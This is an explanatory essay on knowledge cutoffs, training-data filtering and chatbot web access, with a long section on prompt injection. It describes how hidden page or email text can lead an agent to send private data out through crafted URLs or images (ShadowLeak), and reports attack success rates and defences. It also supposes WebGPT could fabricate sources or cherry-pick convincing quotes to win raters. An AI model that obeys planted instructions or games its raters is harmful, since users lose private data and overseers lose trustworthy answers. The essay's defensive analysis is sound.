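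Supplying the date does not help if the model treats it as part of a story. In the post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes using the model to edit an article on recent events in AI. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model treated the article as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". A commenter on another post, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, wondered whether training against prompt injection had made the model more likely to doubt strange claims about its situation. That is only a guess, but if it is right, one safeguard made the effects of another worse.

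The same error is more serious when people ask about the news. On 3 January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning WIRED asked the free default versions of several chatbots about it, according to extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Its reported cutoff was September 2024, about 15 months before the capture.

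WIRED described such answers as expected behaviour for a model with a cutoff. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its staff asked ChatGPT the same question two days later and got the right answer because it searched the web this time. OpenAI probably had not retrained the model in between, so the Tow Center attributed the first answer to a failure to search.

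The capture happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, and without search ChatGPT did not find out about it. It also erred by flatly denying the event. With a better sense of the date, it could have answered that the capture might be more recent than its training data.

### What a reported cutoff guarantees

A cutoff can only work as a safeguard against newer information if the model lacks that information. Researchers who test models on forecasting also depend on this, because a model that has already learned an outcome is not predicting it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls reported cutoffs "more of a guideline than a guarantee". Developers publish them to warn users that later information may be unreliable. Some dates cover only pretraining, and human feedback collected afterwards can bring newer facts into the model.

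Paleka and colleagues found possible evidence that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o knew about events after its reported cutoff of October 2023, though it normally denied this. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. The date became public only on 8 November, but news reports in October had discussed a possible visit, so the model might have guessed.

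The news test cannot settle the question because this version of GPT-4o declined 99% of the questions about events after October 2023, and a model can decline a question that it is able to answer.

Newer facts can also enter through the system prompt. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's chatbot, which had a cutoff of November 2024, had a system prompt mentioning Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration.

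The release date is a firmer limit, because a model's weights cannot contain anything written after the developer last changed them. Outsiders can easily check that a downloadable model has not changed since its release, but if a model runs only on the company's servers, they have to trust that the company has not updated it under the same name. Where the release date is too strict a limit, Paleka and colleagues suggest allowing a margin of a few months after the reported cutoff.

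The reported cutoff is a poor guide to whether a model has learned something published around that date, so a developer who wanted to keep a dangerous new discovery out of the model would have to search the training data for it, including the feedback collected later. A cutoff also does not protect against older dangerous material.

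## What a knowledge cutoff keeps from users, for good and ill

A model cannot have learned anything written after its training data ended. If a company discloses a flaw in its software in June, a model with a March cutoff has no stored knowledge of that disclosure. If a murder case makes a suspect famous in May, the model cannot repeat the rumours about him from memory. In this respect a cutoff is stronger than refusal training, because users can often get round a refusal by rewording the request, but they cannot extract information the model never learned. It also requires no extra work from the developer, since every model has a cutoff.

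A knowledge cutoff has gaps as a safeguard. Dangerous information from before the cutoff stays in the model, users can paste newer text into the conversation, and the model may generate a false answer about a later event. Cheng and colleagues also showed that the reported date is only a rough guide to how recent a model's training data is.

### Looking for the harm a cutoff prevents

No published study appears to have measured harm that a cutoff prevented. The closest evidence comes from security tests of AI agents, models that use software tools to complete tasks in many steps. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether an agent without internet access could reproduce known flaws in the Linux operating system from their published fixes. The agent reproduced 48.3% of the flaws disclosed before the model's cutoff and 45.2% of those disclosed afterwards. At a higher setting of the same model, the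 rates were 58.6% and 52.4%.

These drops are small, so most of the agent's success did not depend on having read about the flaw in training. But the test assumes that the attacker already has the repair, which reveals a good deal about the flaw. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gave models the harder job of finding flaws in Windows for themselves. For the four models with published cutoffs, the odds of finding a flaw repaired after the cutoff were 0.92 times the odds for one repaired before it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 1.83, so the true odds could be anywhere from about half as high to nearly twice as high.

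A knowledge cutoff may be relatively poor at keeping software flaws from users, because a capable model can find a flaw by studying the program. A cutoff should better protect facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as a stranger's new home address.

A model with a knowledge cutoff can still know a lot about biology. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those models had cutoffs too, but the concern was about what they had already learned.

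Newer text can also reach a model through the conversation. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), agents trying to exploit operating-system flaws succeeded in 37 of 495 attempts (7.5%) without reference material and in 113 of 495 (22.8%) when given a published demonstration of the flaw. The study could not compare older and newer flaws, because only three were more recent than a model's cutoff. Still, supplying a document made far more difference than the few percentage points that separated flaws on either side of a cutoff in *Patch-to-PoC*. The two studies used different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

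When nobody supplies the newer text, the model may make something up. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that do not exist, which, like events after the cutoff, are absent from the training data. Of 64 replies that declined to answer and were checked by hand, 11 still contained false or invented details. One said that a "Delta Air train crash" was not widely known, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport in 2017.

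When ChatGPT denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured, it made up details of this sort. The writer Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that the reply then blamed the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, also got the news wrong, but Claude and Google's chatbot did not. Invented details like these about a newly famous murder suspect could be as damaging as remembered rumours.

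### Outdated medical answers

The harms of outdated knowledge are easier to measure than the benefits. Medical advice is a good test because professional societies publish dated revisions of their guidelines. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, for example, has changed its treatment guidelines as new drugs became available, so its 2018 recommendations may be out of date.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built a test called TempoMed-Bench from 721 such changes. Each question offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible recommendations that match neither version, and "I don't know". The models answered without looking anything up. The table shows the percentage of each kind of reply for six of the fourteen models. It leaves out invalid replies, which were about 9% of the total for the three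 OpenAI models and almost zero for the others.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Neither | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.3 | 15.9 | 6.2 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 |

GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation in about one of every seven questions, five times as often as it chose one that was in neither guideline. Most of its medical errors were therefore recommendations that had once been correct, which makes them hard for a patient to spot, and an old web page may well confirm them.

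GPT-4o gave half as many outdated answers as GPT-5, mainly because it answered fewer questions. It replied "I don't know" to more than a third of them and also gave far fewer current answers. Of the recommendations it did choose, 14% were outdated, compared with 17% for GPT-5.

A cutoff explains only some of these errors. When Guan and colleagues sorted the questions by the year of the newer guideline, accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. They suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in training text because other authors have had less time to cite them. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that old versions of Wikipedia pages can outnumber the latest one in a model's training data. The multiple-choice format may also hide a drop, since a model can sometimes pick the treatment that sounds newer. Either way, moving the cutoff forward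 by a year would still leave some outdated answers about guidelines published before it.

Search tools did not reliably solve the problem either. One raised GPT-5's accuracy on current recommendations by 5.6 percentage points, and another lowered it by 3.2. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the system retrieved the right guideline along with documents that conflicted with it.

### Stale answers and invented ones

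Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* that an old model asked who coaches a football team does not usually make the mistake of naming the last coach before its cutoff. They asked six small models 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners, using dated records from the public database Wikidata.

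Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C from then on, and a model with a 2022 cutoff is asked in 2026 who coaches the team. If it names B, the answer was correct at the cutoff but has since become obsolete. If it names A, the answer was already out of date at the cutoff, an error that Elbadry and colleagues call stale recall. If it names D, who never coached the team, the answer is an invention, which they call a confabulation.

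The counts for the six models add up to 2,989 wrong answers in these three categories, all on facts that had changed since the cutoff. Only 396 of these (about 13%) named the person or owner in place at the cutoff, which is the error people would most expect from a cutoff. Another 454 named an earlier person or owner, and 2,139 (72%) matched nobody in the records and were apparently invented.

The share of invented answers is probably too high, because the records have gaps and the matching software can miss variants of a name. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and many of the facts were obscure. The models gave even more wrong answers about facts that had not changed since the cutoff, and it isn't clear that a later cutoff would have prevented those errors.

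Elbadry and colleagues found that a model's confidence was a poor guide to whether its answer was outdated. They tested whether various methods could rank a changed fact above an unchanged one, which guessing would do half the time. Methods based on confidence, consistency or signs of error averaged between 49% and 56%. One common measure missed 55% of the outdated answers at the threshold they tried. The models often gave a former office-holder's name as confidently as a current one.

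A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity did much better, at 80% to 93%. The models therefore contained some information about which facts were likely to have changed, even though their answers did not show it. A developer could use such a classifier to decide when to search. In a simulation that allowed checks on 20% of the questions, the classifier caught 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 45% for a confidence measure.

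Old knowledge also creates security problems. Programs usually rely on libraries, packages of code written by other people, and a programmer has to choose a version of each. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) found that ten models routinely specified versions with known security flaws, and that at least nine of them favoured some of the same flawed versions. Older versions appear more often in training text, and researchers have had longer to find their flaws. Prompt instructions did little to help, although outside software can check the versions. This weakens the case for a cutoff as protection against newly disclosed flaws. A model that has not learned about a flaw cannot explain it to an attacker from memory, but it may also recommend the flawed software to other users.

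### Removing a subject instead of a date

A knowledge cutoff excludes everything published after a certain date, including election results and cake recipes as well as any dangerous discoveries. A developer who wants to keep a model from learning how to make a biological weapon can instead search the training data for text on that subject and remove it, whatever its date.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, designed such a filter and trained models from scratch on what it left. The filter has two stages:

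1. A program looks for words from a list of specialist biology terms, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents pass at this stage, at very little cost.
2. A small classifier reads each remaining document and estimates how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge. It rejects those above a threshold and returns the rest to the training data.

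The second stage, a classifier, keeps harmless biology documents that happen to contain the listed words. It used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In their experiments, however, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the main body of text with the word list alone, removing 8.4% of the documents. They used the classifier only on a smaller collection for the last part of pretraining, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

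Testing real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, so the researchers used questions on related but fairly harmless biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where clues in the wording can help. They appeared to do as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

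The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models were still resistant to relearning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training in absolute terms. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding enough good text.

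But the filtered models answered questions on the removed subject well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, reduced this ability. None of the defences withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

Subject filtering therefore shares one of the cutoff's main weaknesses, and web access makes that weakness worse by fetching the missing text automatically. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because a person who can find the passage could read it themselves. The argument is convincing for a single fact, but the tripled success rate in the software tests suggests that it is less convincing for a long technical document that the person cannot understand or use without help.

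### Filtering word by word

Removing whole documents from training data is wasteful. A long article on hydroponic farming may mention salmonella in one sentence, and a document-level filter for medical knowledge must either discard the whole article or keep that sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

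The researchers first labelled each token in a sample of text as medical or non-medical, using features inside an existing language model. They then trained a smaller classifier on those labels and ran it over the whole training set. In one version of the method, the new model still received the medical tokens as input but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced the medical tokens, so the model never received them.

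Replacing individual tokens with placeholders had a larger effect than removing whole documents. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document removal, it did as well as one trained with about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical examinations. They lost a little ability in biology, but Rathi and Radford detected no loss in other sciences or the humanities. When asked about common health problems, the token-filtered models tended to produce repetition or confident nonsense, such as a claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

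Such nonsense shows that a model without knowledge of a subject still needs training to decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford found that after refusal training, the model with placeholders declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals on other subjects. The model trained without medical documents did worse, because it also refused many ordinary requests.

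Other work supports the general approach. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that protein models, which learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text, lost ability on viral proteins but not on other proteins when viral proteins were left out of the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added pretraining steps that push a model away from medical text. Restoring the medical knowledge of a one-billion-parameter model then took over 20 times as much further training text as it did after filtering alone.

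All of these language models are much smaller than those behind leading chatbots. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether models can piece together dangerous knowledge from text that is harmless on its own.

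The same review also lists narrow scientific topics among the cases where filtering works poorly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering also does little against behaviour such as abusive language because a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive, whereas precise technical facts come from a small part of the training text.

Developers' public descriptions of their own filters are much less detailed than these experiments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing personal data and sexual content from Beam's training text, and leaves filters for individual harms to future versions. Unlike a cutoff, removing personal data by type can protect people whose details were online long before the training data ended.

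### The censorship objection

A filter that can remove information about virology can also remove information about a massacre. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that safety researchers are improving techniques that governments and companies can use to control information. It cites a Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and build lists of forbidden keywords, including phrases about subverting state power. The Chinese Communist Party's official newspaper has also developed a set of approved training text.

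Such control can also affect models that the government doesn't regulate. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese, because state censorship had already shaped the available text in that language. This can happen without the models' developers intending it or knowing about it.

The objection is stronger against filtering than against refusals. Ball and Hackemann describe an argument that tricks for getting past refusals are a kind of "freedom insurance", much as VPNs help people get round blocked websites. Such tricks would recover little from a filtered model, because it has not learned the forbidden facts. O'Brien and colleagues value a safeguard that resists further training, and a censor would value that resistance just as much. A cutoff is less useful to a censor because it removes a government's account of last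 month's protest along with its critics' accounts, and leaves both sides' older material in place.

One could reply, correctly, that governments have other means of censorship and can ban a foreign chatbot, but that does not help people whose only permitted chatbot has gaps they cannot see. Ball and Hackemann also consider the reply that laws and courts prevent such misuse, and answer that this depends on a state willing to enforce them.

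The best reply is that giving up safety filtering would do little to stop censorship. Keyword lists are old and simple, and a government that controls a developer can order it to use them whatever safety researchers do. The public would also lose a safeguard against weapons. Ball and Hackemann do not want safety research to stop. They want developers to disclose their methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They also call for tests that reveal what a model suppresses, and for competition between models so that users can compare answers.

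When a filter removes text on dangerous subjects, publishing that text would give attackers a convenient library. O'Brien and colleagues therefore published their filtering code and models but withheld the removed text. Outsiders can then see which subjects the filter targets, and it would be hard to hide a filter that also searched for political names. This approach works only where developers are free to publish, so it distinguishes open filtering from secret filtering but does not stop censorship.

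### Full knowledge for vetted users

Filtering also keeps knowledge from people who need it for good reasons, such as vaccine researchers. Rathi and Radford propose that a developer give the public a filtered model and give vetted users a fully capable one. The developer could make the second model by continuing to train the filtered one on the missing subject instead of starting from scratch. This would cost the developer relatively little, although an attacker would still find it expensive.

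O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to do this with one model. Since a filtered model can use knowledge supplied in the prompt, a developer could connect it to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users, and later withdraw a user's access without changing the model. This makes use of filtering's main weakness, but it works only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Once people can download the model, they can connect it to any database.

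Both proposals depend on vetting users, which some developers already do for models with strong hacking abilities. If the vetting is too loose, the dangerous knowledge reaches the people the filter was meant to stop, but overly strict vetting may leave a student or a researcher at a little-known institution with only the public model. Vetting also lets the developer decide who may learn what, so the censorship objection applies to the list of approved users as well as the list of removed subjects.

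## Web access: the risks it opens and the ways to restrict it

Web access can give a chatbot text that a knowledge cutoff or a training-data filter kept from the model, such as this morning's news or a dangerous technical document. It also exposes the chatbot to pages written to manipulate it, and can allow private information in the conversation to leak.

### From a question to a web page

Suppose a user has connected a chatbot to her mailbox and asks whether she can still get a refund on a hotel booking. The model finds the confirmation email and writes a search query, which the surrounding software passes to a search engine. The model chooses a result, and the software fetches the page and adds its text to the conversation. The model then answers or, if it has the tools, cancels the booking.

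A search query can leak information. If the model includes a hotel booking number in the query, the search company receives it. Fetching the hotel's page then sends a request to the hotel's website, which probably records it.

A web page the model reads may be wrong or out of date, and the model may repeat its errors. The page may also contain an indirect prompt injection, which is text an attacker has planted to give the model instructions. This can work because the model receives the user's question and the page as one long text and has to judge which parts to obey. The user may not notice the instructions, since the attacker can write them in white on a white background.

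Mistakes and attacks do more damage when the model can act on websites. Browser agents are models that operate a web browser for the user. Anthropic points out that they can fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and that attackers can exploit all of these actions. In the hotel example, an agent might cancel the wrong booking by mistake, or hidden instructions might make it pay for a new one.

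### WebGPT and the burden of proof

About a year before ChatGPT's launch, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI analysed several of these risks in *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a version of GPT-3 they had trained to use a text-only browser. At each step, the model received the question and part of a page, and issued one command. It could search Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase or save a quotation. After at most 100 actions, it wrote an answer from the saved quotations. Raters preferred the best model's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time.

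WebGPT sometimes quoted unreliable sources, although Bing filtered some out and the raters had instructions to favour trustworthy ones. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, it answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues picked this example to illustrate a failure, so it does not show how often such failures happened. The question came from a test of questions that people often get wrong, on which WebGPT gave true answers more often than GPT-3 did.

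The quotations were meant to make answers easier to check, because judging whether a source supports a claim takes much less work than researching the claim. But Nakano and colleagues warned that this training method also rewards a model for picking quotations that convince the raters, even ones that misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They also worried that citations would make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative than they were, so that people would rely on them too much.

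WebGPT used the live web both during and after training. If the model could fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if nobody taught it to do this, reinforcement learning would probably make it repeat the behavior if it once tried it by chance and scored well.

Nakano and colleagues judged this risk to be very low for WebGPT. The model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and it was not nearly capable enough to break out of those limits. They argued that developers of more capable models should face a heavier burden of proof before allowing web access, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests, which deliberately give a model a chance to misbehave and alert the developer if it does.

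This analysis treated the model as the likely source of harm, and its discussion of live web access did not cover hostile pages. WebGPT's design still gave some protection against them. The model had no access to anyone's mailbox, and it could only follow existing links, so it could not create a web address containing private information. A chatbot that can read a user's files and open any address lacks both protections.

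The principle about the burden of proof is sensible, but it does not say how much or what kind of evidence a given level of capability requires. Developers have since given far more capable models much wider web access, including the use of forms and buttons. The evidence they publish is mostly success rates for simulated attacks.

### A browser that could only read

The browsing plugin that OpenAI announced in March 2023 had restrictions similar to WebGPT's. It found pages through Bing, whose "safe mode" kept some objectionable content out of the results. It ran separately from OpenAI's other systems, so that a problem in the browser would be less likely to affect them. OpenAI kept the first release small partly because its testers found that unprotected plugins could carry out prompt injections and misuse the information ChatGPT sent them.

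The main restriction was that the browsing plugin could make only GET requests, which retrieve pages from a website. Submitting a form or paying for something usually takes another kind of request, so the plugin could read a hotel's refund policy but could not submit its cancellation form. OpenAI wrote that this restriction "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks.

The rule is incomplete partly because some websites break the convention behind it. A GET request is supposed to change nothing on the site, but on some sites opening a link can log a user out or delete a file. This is most dangerous when the browser is logged in to someone's account.

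A more general problem is that a web request can carry data out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends a website the full URL it requests, and that websites commonly log these URLs. A URL can contain almost any text. If hidden instructions persuade a model to add the user's home address to a link on the attacker's site, the attacker receives it as soon as the model opens the link, even if the page is blank.

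The Record describes a flaw of this kind, called ShadowLeak, which OpenAI has fixed. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that does long research tasks and can read a user's email. Hidden text in an ordinary-looking email could make the agent find an employee's name and address in the inbox and send them to an attacker's server by opening a link. The employee did not have to click anything. The researchers who found the flaw reported that it left no trace on the employer's own network, so the theft would have been very hard to notice.

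Private data could also leak through the chat window. Willison (2023) describes how a prompt injection could make ChatGPT display an image from an outside server, with private data in the image's address. The user's browser sent the data to that server when it loaded the image, so limiting ChatGPT's browsing tool would not have prevented the leak. In December 2023, OpenAI began checking whether images were safe before displaying them.

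By 2026 OpenAI had limited which pages ChatGPT loads automatically. According to AI News, an independent index must already have recorded the page's exact address on the public web. An address containing someone's private details is unlikely to be in the index, so ChatGPT warns the user instead of loading the page automatically. OpenAI also describes a check, Safe Url, that looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party. It either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

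These checks are more precise than the GET-only rule because they are based on what a request would reveal. But a harmless page that is too new or obscure for the index can trigger a warning, and users who see many warnings may stop reading them. The checks also don't protect against false information or hidden instructions on a well-known page.

### Browse with Bing and Bing Chat

Paywalled articles, rather than these dangers, led to the best-known withdrawal of web access from ChatGPT. OpenAI opened its browsing feature, Browse with Bing, to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, its paid service, in mid-May 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI disables ChatGPT browsing with clumsy justification*. (Lazzaro (2023), in *ChatGPT plugs into the internet’s real-time data firehose—again*, puts the release in June.) Users soon found that the feature could show them articles from behind news sites' paywalls.

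OpenAI switched the feature off in July. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall access flaw* quotes the company's statement that ChatGPT might "inadvertently fulfill" a request for a page's full text and that OpenAI wanted "to do right by content owners". Lazzaro adds that the feature had bypassed privacy settings. CIO Dive attributes the decision to negative user feedback, but the statement it quotes mentions only content owners.

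The Decoder was sceptical of OpenAI's explanation. It noted that other tools for getting round paywalls were widely available, and argued that chatbots cost publishers far more by reusing their freely available text. It thought OpenAI was protecting its own reputation, because evading a paywall is an obvious breach of the rules. The withdrawal can therefore have done little for publishers' income, but that does not settle OpenAI's motive. On either account, OpenAI was not trying to protect ChatGPT's users, although turning Browse off also stopped hostile pages from reaching them through it.

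Browse returned in late September for Plus and Enterprise customers, with links to its sources. Publishers had begun to restrict OpenAI's access to their sites. In August the company had explained how to block GPTBot, the program that collects text for training future models. By the end of September, more than a quarter of the top 1,000 websites were blocking it, according to an analysis cited by CIO Dive. The browsing plugin used a different identifier but also followed sites' instructions blocking access. When a site blocked it, users sometimes saw the message "click failed".

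Microsoft also restricted its Bing chatbot within days of its launch in February 2023, but it only shortened conversations and left web search on. The chatbot's access to web pages was limited, however. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin, a Bing executive, who confirmed that when a user supplied a web address, the chatbot read the latest copy in Bing's search index and made "No live HTTP requests". Parakhin gave no safety reason for this in that comment, and a search company has little need to fetch a page again when it already has a copy. But this design prevented the chatbot from passing data to a website by opening one of its pages.

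### Summaries of pages that nobody had opened

A chatbot without web access avoids these problems, but users may not realise that it is offline. The original ChatGPT sometimes invented a summary when a user pasted in a link, as it did when Willison gave it the address of a news article he had made up. When he gave Bing Chat the same address, it found no such page and searched for the words in the address instead. It then reported that the article was not available and summarised other sources on the subject.

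ChatGPT also invented the contents of real links. In Willison's example, it was asked to list the processors on a Microsoft page about Windows 11, and its answer would have persuaded most people that it had read the page. Such an invention is harder to spot than one about a non-existent article, because the page exists and some of the list may be right.

GPT-4 did a little better when it came out in March 2023. In one test, it explained that it could not access live websites. In another, it described an opinion piece that Taylor Swift had supposedly written for the news site Ars Technica, again from a made-up web address. Willison could not find a pattern in when it declined and when it made something up.

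The browsing feature reduced the confusion by showing when ChatGPT had opened a page. A developer could add a similar indicator to an offline chatbot, because the surrounding software can detect whether it has fetched anything. A message such as "ChatGPT has not opened this link" would not depend on the model's judgement.

Even when a chatbot links to its sources, users need to open them and check the answer. Lazzaro cites a journalist who tested Google's chatbot Bard on his own email. Bard repeatedly attributed information to the wrong messages and made some of it up.

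Users of an offline chatbot can paste in the text of a web page, but this takes effort and does not prevent prompt injection, because a document can contain hidden instructions whether the chatbot fetches it or the user uploads it. Being offline mainly stops the chatbot from sending information out in response to such instructions.

### Training models to ignore hidden instructions

If models reliably ignored instructions in the pages they read, developers could relax many of the restrictions on web access. Several developers have published success rates for simulated attacks. The table gives figures for 2026 models from VentureBeat, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Gray Swan is a security firm that tests AI models. The last column gives results with extra safeguards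 around the model, where the source reports them separately.

| Model | Test | Success rate | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding task, 200 attempts | 0% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% | |
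| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | 3.77% | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | 3.32% | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | 2.94% | |

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the task. Attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding task, but nearly one in five succeeded at the first attempt when the model operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that browser use was also much riskier than coding for Opus 4.8 before Anthropic's safeguards were applied. The tasks and attacks may have differed between the two models, so their coding figures do not show that the newer one was weaker.

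Hidden instructions were also much more effective than open attempts to override the rules. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. It failed about 75 times as often on indirect attacks, although the two sets of attacks may not have been equally well designed.

Persistence helps an attacker a good deal. If every attempt had the same independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be:

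1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack got past an earlier Anthropic model 4.7% of the time. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in 38% of cases with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. Repetition helped less than independence would predict, presumably because the model resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried. Even so, a rate of 3% or 4% may be tolerable if a user meets one hostile page, but much less so if an attacker can send hundreds of emails.

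The most encouraging result is that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 scenarios. But even if those scenarios had been a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would have produced no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers also look for whatever the tests left out, and attacks still succeeded against Opus 5 in some of Gray Swan's more general tests.

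OpenAI's newer models also seem to be getting better at resisting prompt injection. In September 2026 the company described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to such attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

Some of the progress comes from software outside the model. Anthropic tested its Chrome browser extension with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment and adapted its methods between them. With no protection beyond the model itself, 8.0% of the attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, as did 12.0% of those on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Improved safeguards reduced these rates to 1.4% and 2.4%, so attacks succeeded less often on the smaller model with the new safeguards than on the larger one without them.

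All of these rates come from tests the developers chose, and TechRepublic warns that OpenAI's rates do not give the probability of a real breach. That probability also depends on how many hostile pages a user encounters and on what the chatbot can do after an attack succeeds.

### Searching stored copies

A developer can limit the damage even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. Willison (2026) explains that to steal data, an attacker needs a chatbot with access to private information, a way to feed it text, and a way to get the information out. Removing any one of these stops the theft. Taking away a user's files or all outside text would make the chatbot much less useful, so Willison considers it easiest to block the ways information can be sent out.

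Offline search removes part of this risk. ChatGPT searches an index and stored copies of web pages that OpenAI keeps. If a hidden instruction tells the model to open an address on the attacker's site, the software looks for a stored copy and sends nothing to the site. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* presents the feature mainly as a way to help organisations with strict data-handling rules, because it also makes their queries less likely to go to an outside search company.

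The drawback is that some pages are missing and others are old. Missing pages may include new or rarely visited ones, those on sites that block automated visitors, and anything behind a login. OpenAI does not promise to refresh a given page by any particular time. The results do not always include the date of the stored copy, so a user checking a medical guideline or the price of a flight may not be able to tell whether the answer is current. OpenAI advises against using the feature to get the latest information or to prove what a page contained at a certain time.

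OpenAI also offers offline search as part of Lockdown Mode, a stricter setting that it introduced for organisations in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a setting for a small number of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Lockdown Mode turns off live browsing, Deep Research and the agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on its own. It also stops ChatGPT from downloading files or retrieving images from the web, but users can still upload files and generate images.

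These limits do not depend on a model's ability to recognise an attack. Willison regards this as crucial, because a devious attacker can also fool an AI system built to detect deception. A rule that blocks all live requests works the same way however persuasive the hidden text is.

The rule leaves the model open to manipulation. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges that stored pages and uploaded files can still contain hidden instructions, which may lead to wrong answers. Data can also leave through connected apps. For personal accounts, the mode blocks live connections and changes to outside services where they conflict with its protections, but organisations choose which apps to allow. OpenAI advises them against permitting actions whose results an attacker might see. For example, an app that posts messages on a public page could publish a stolen password. The mode also does not affect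 network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

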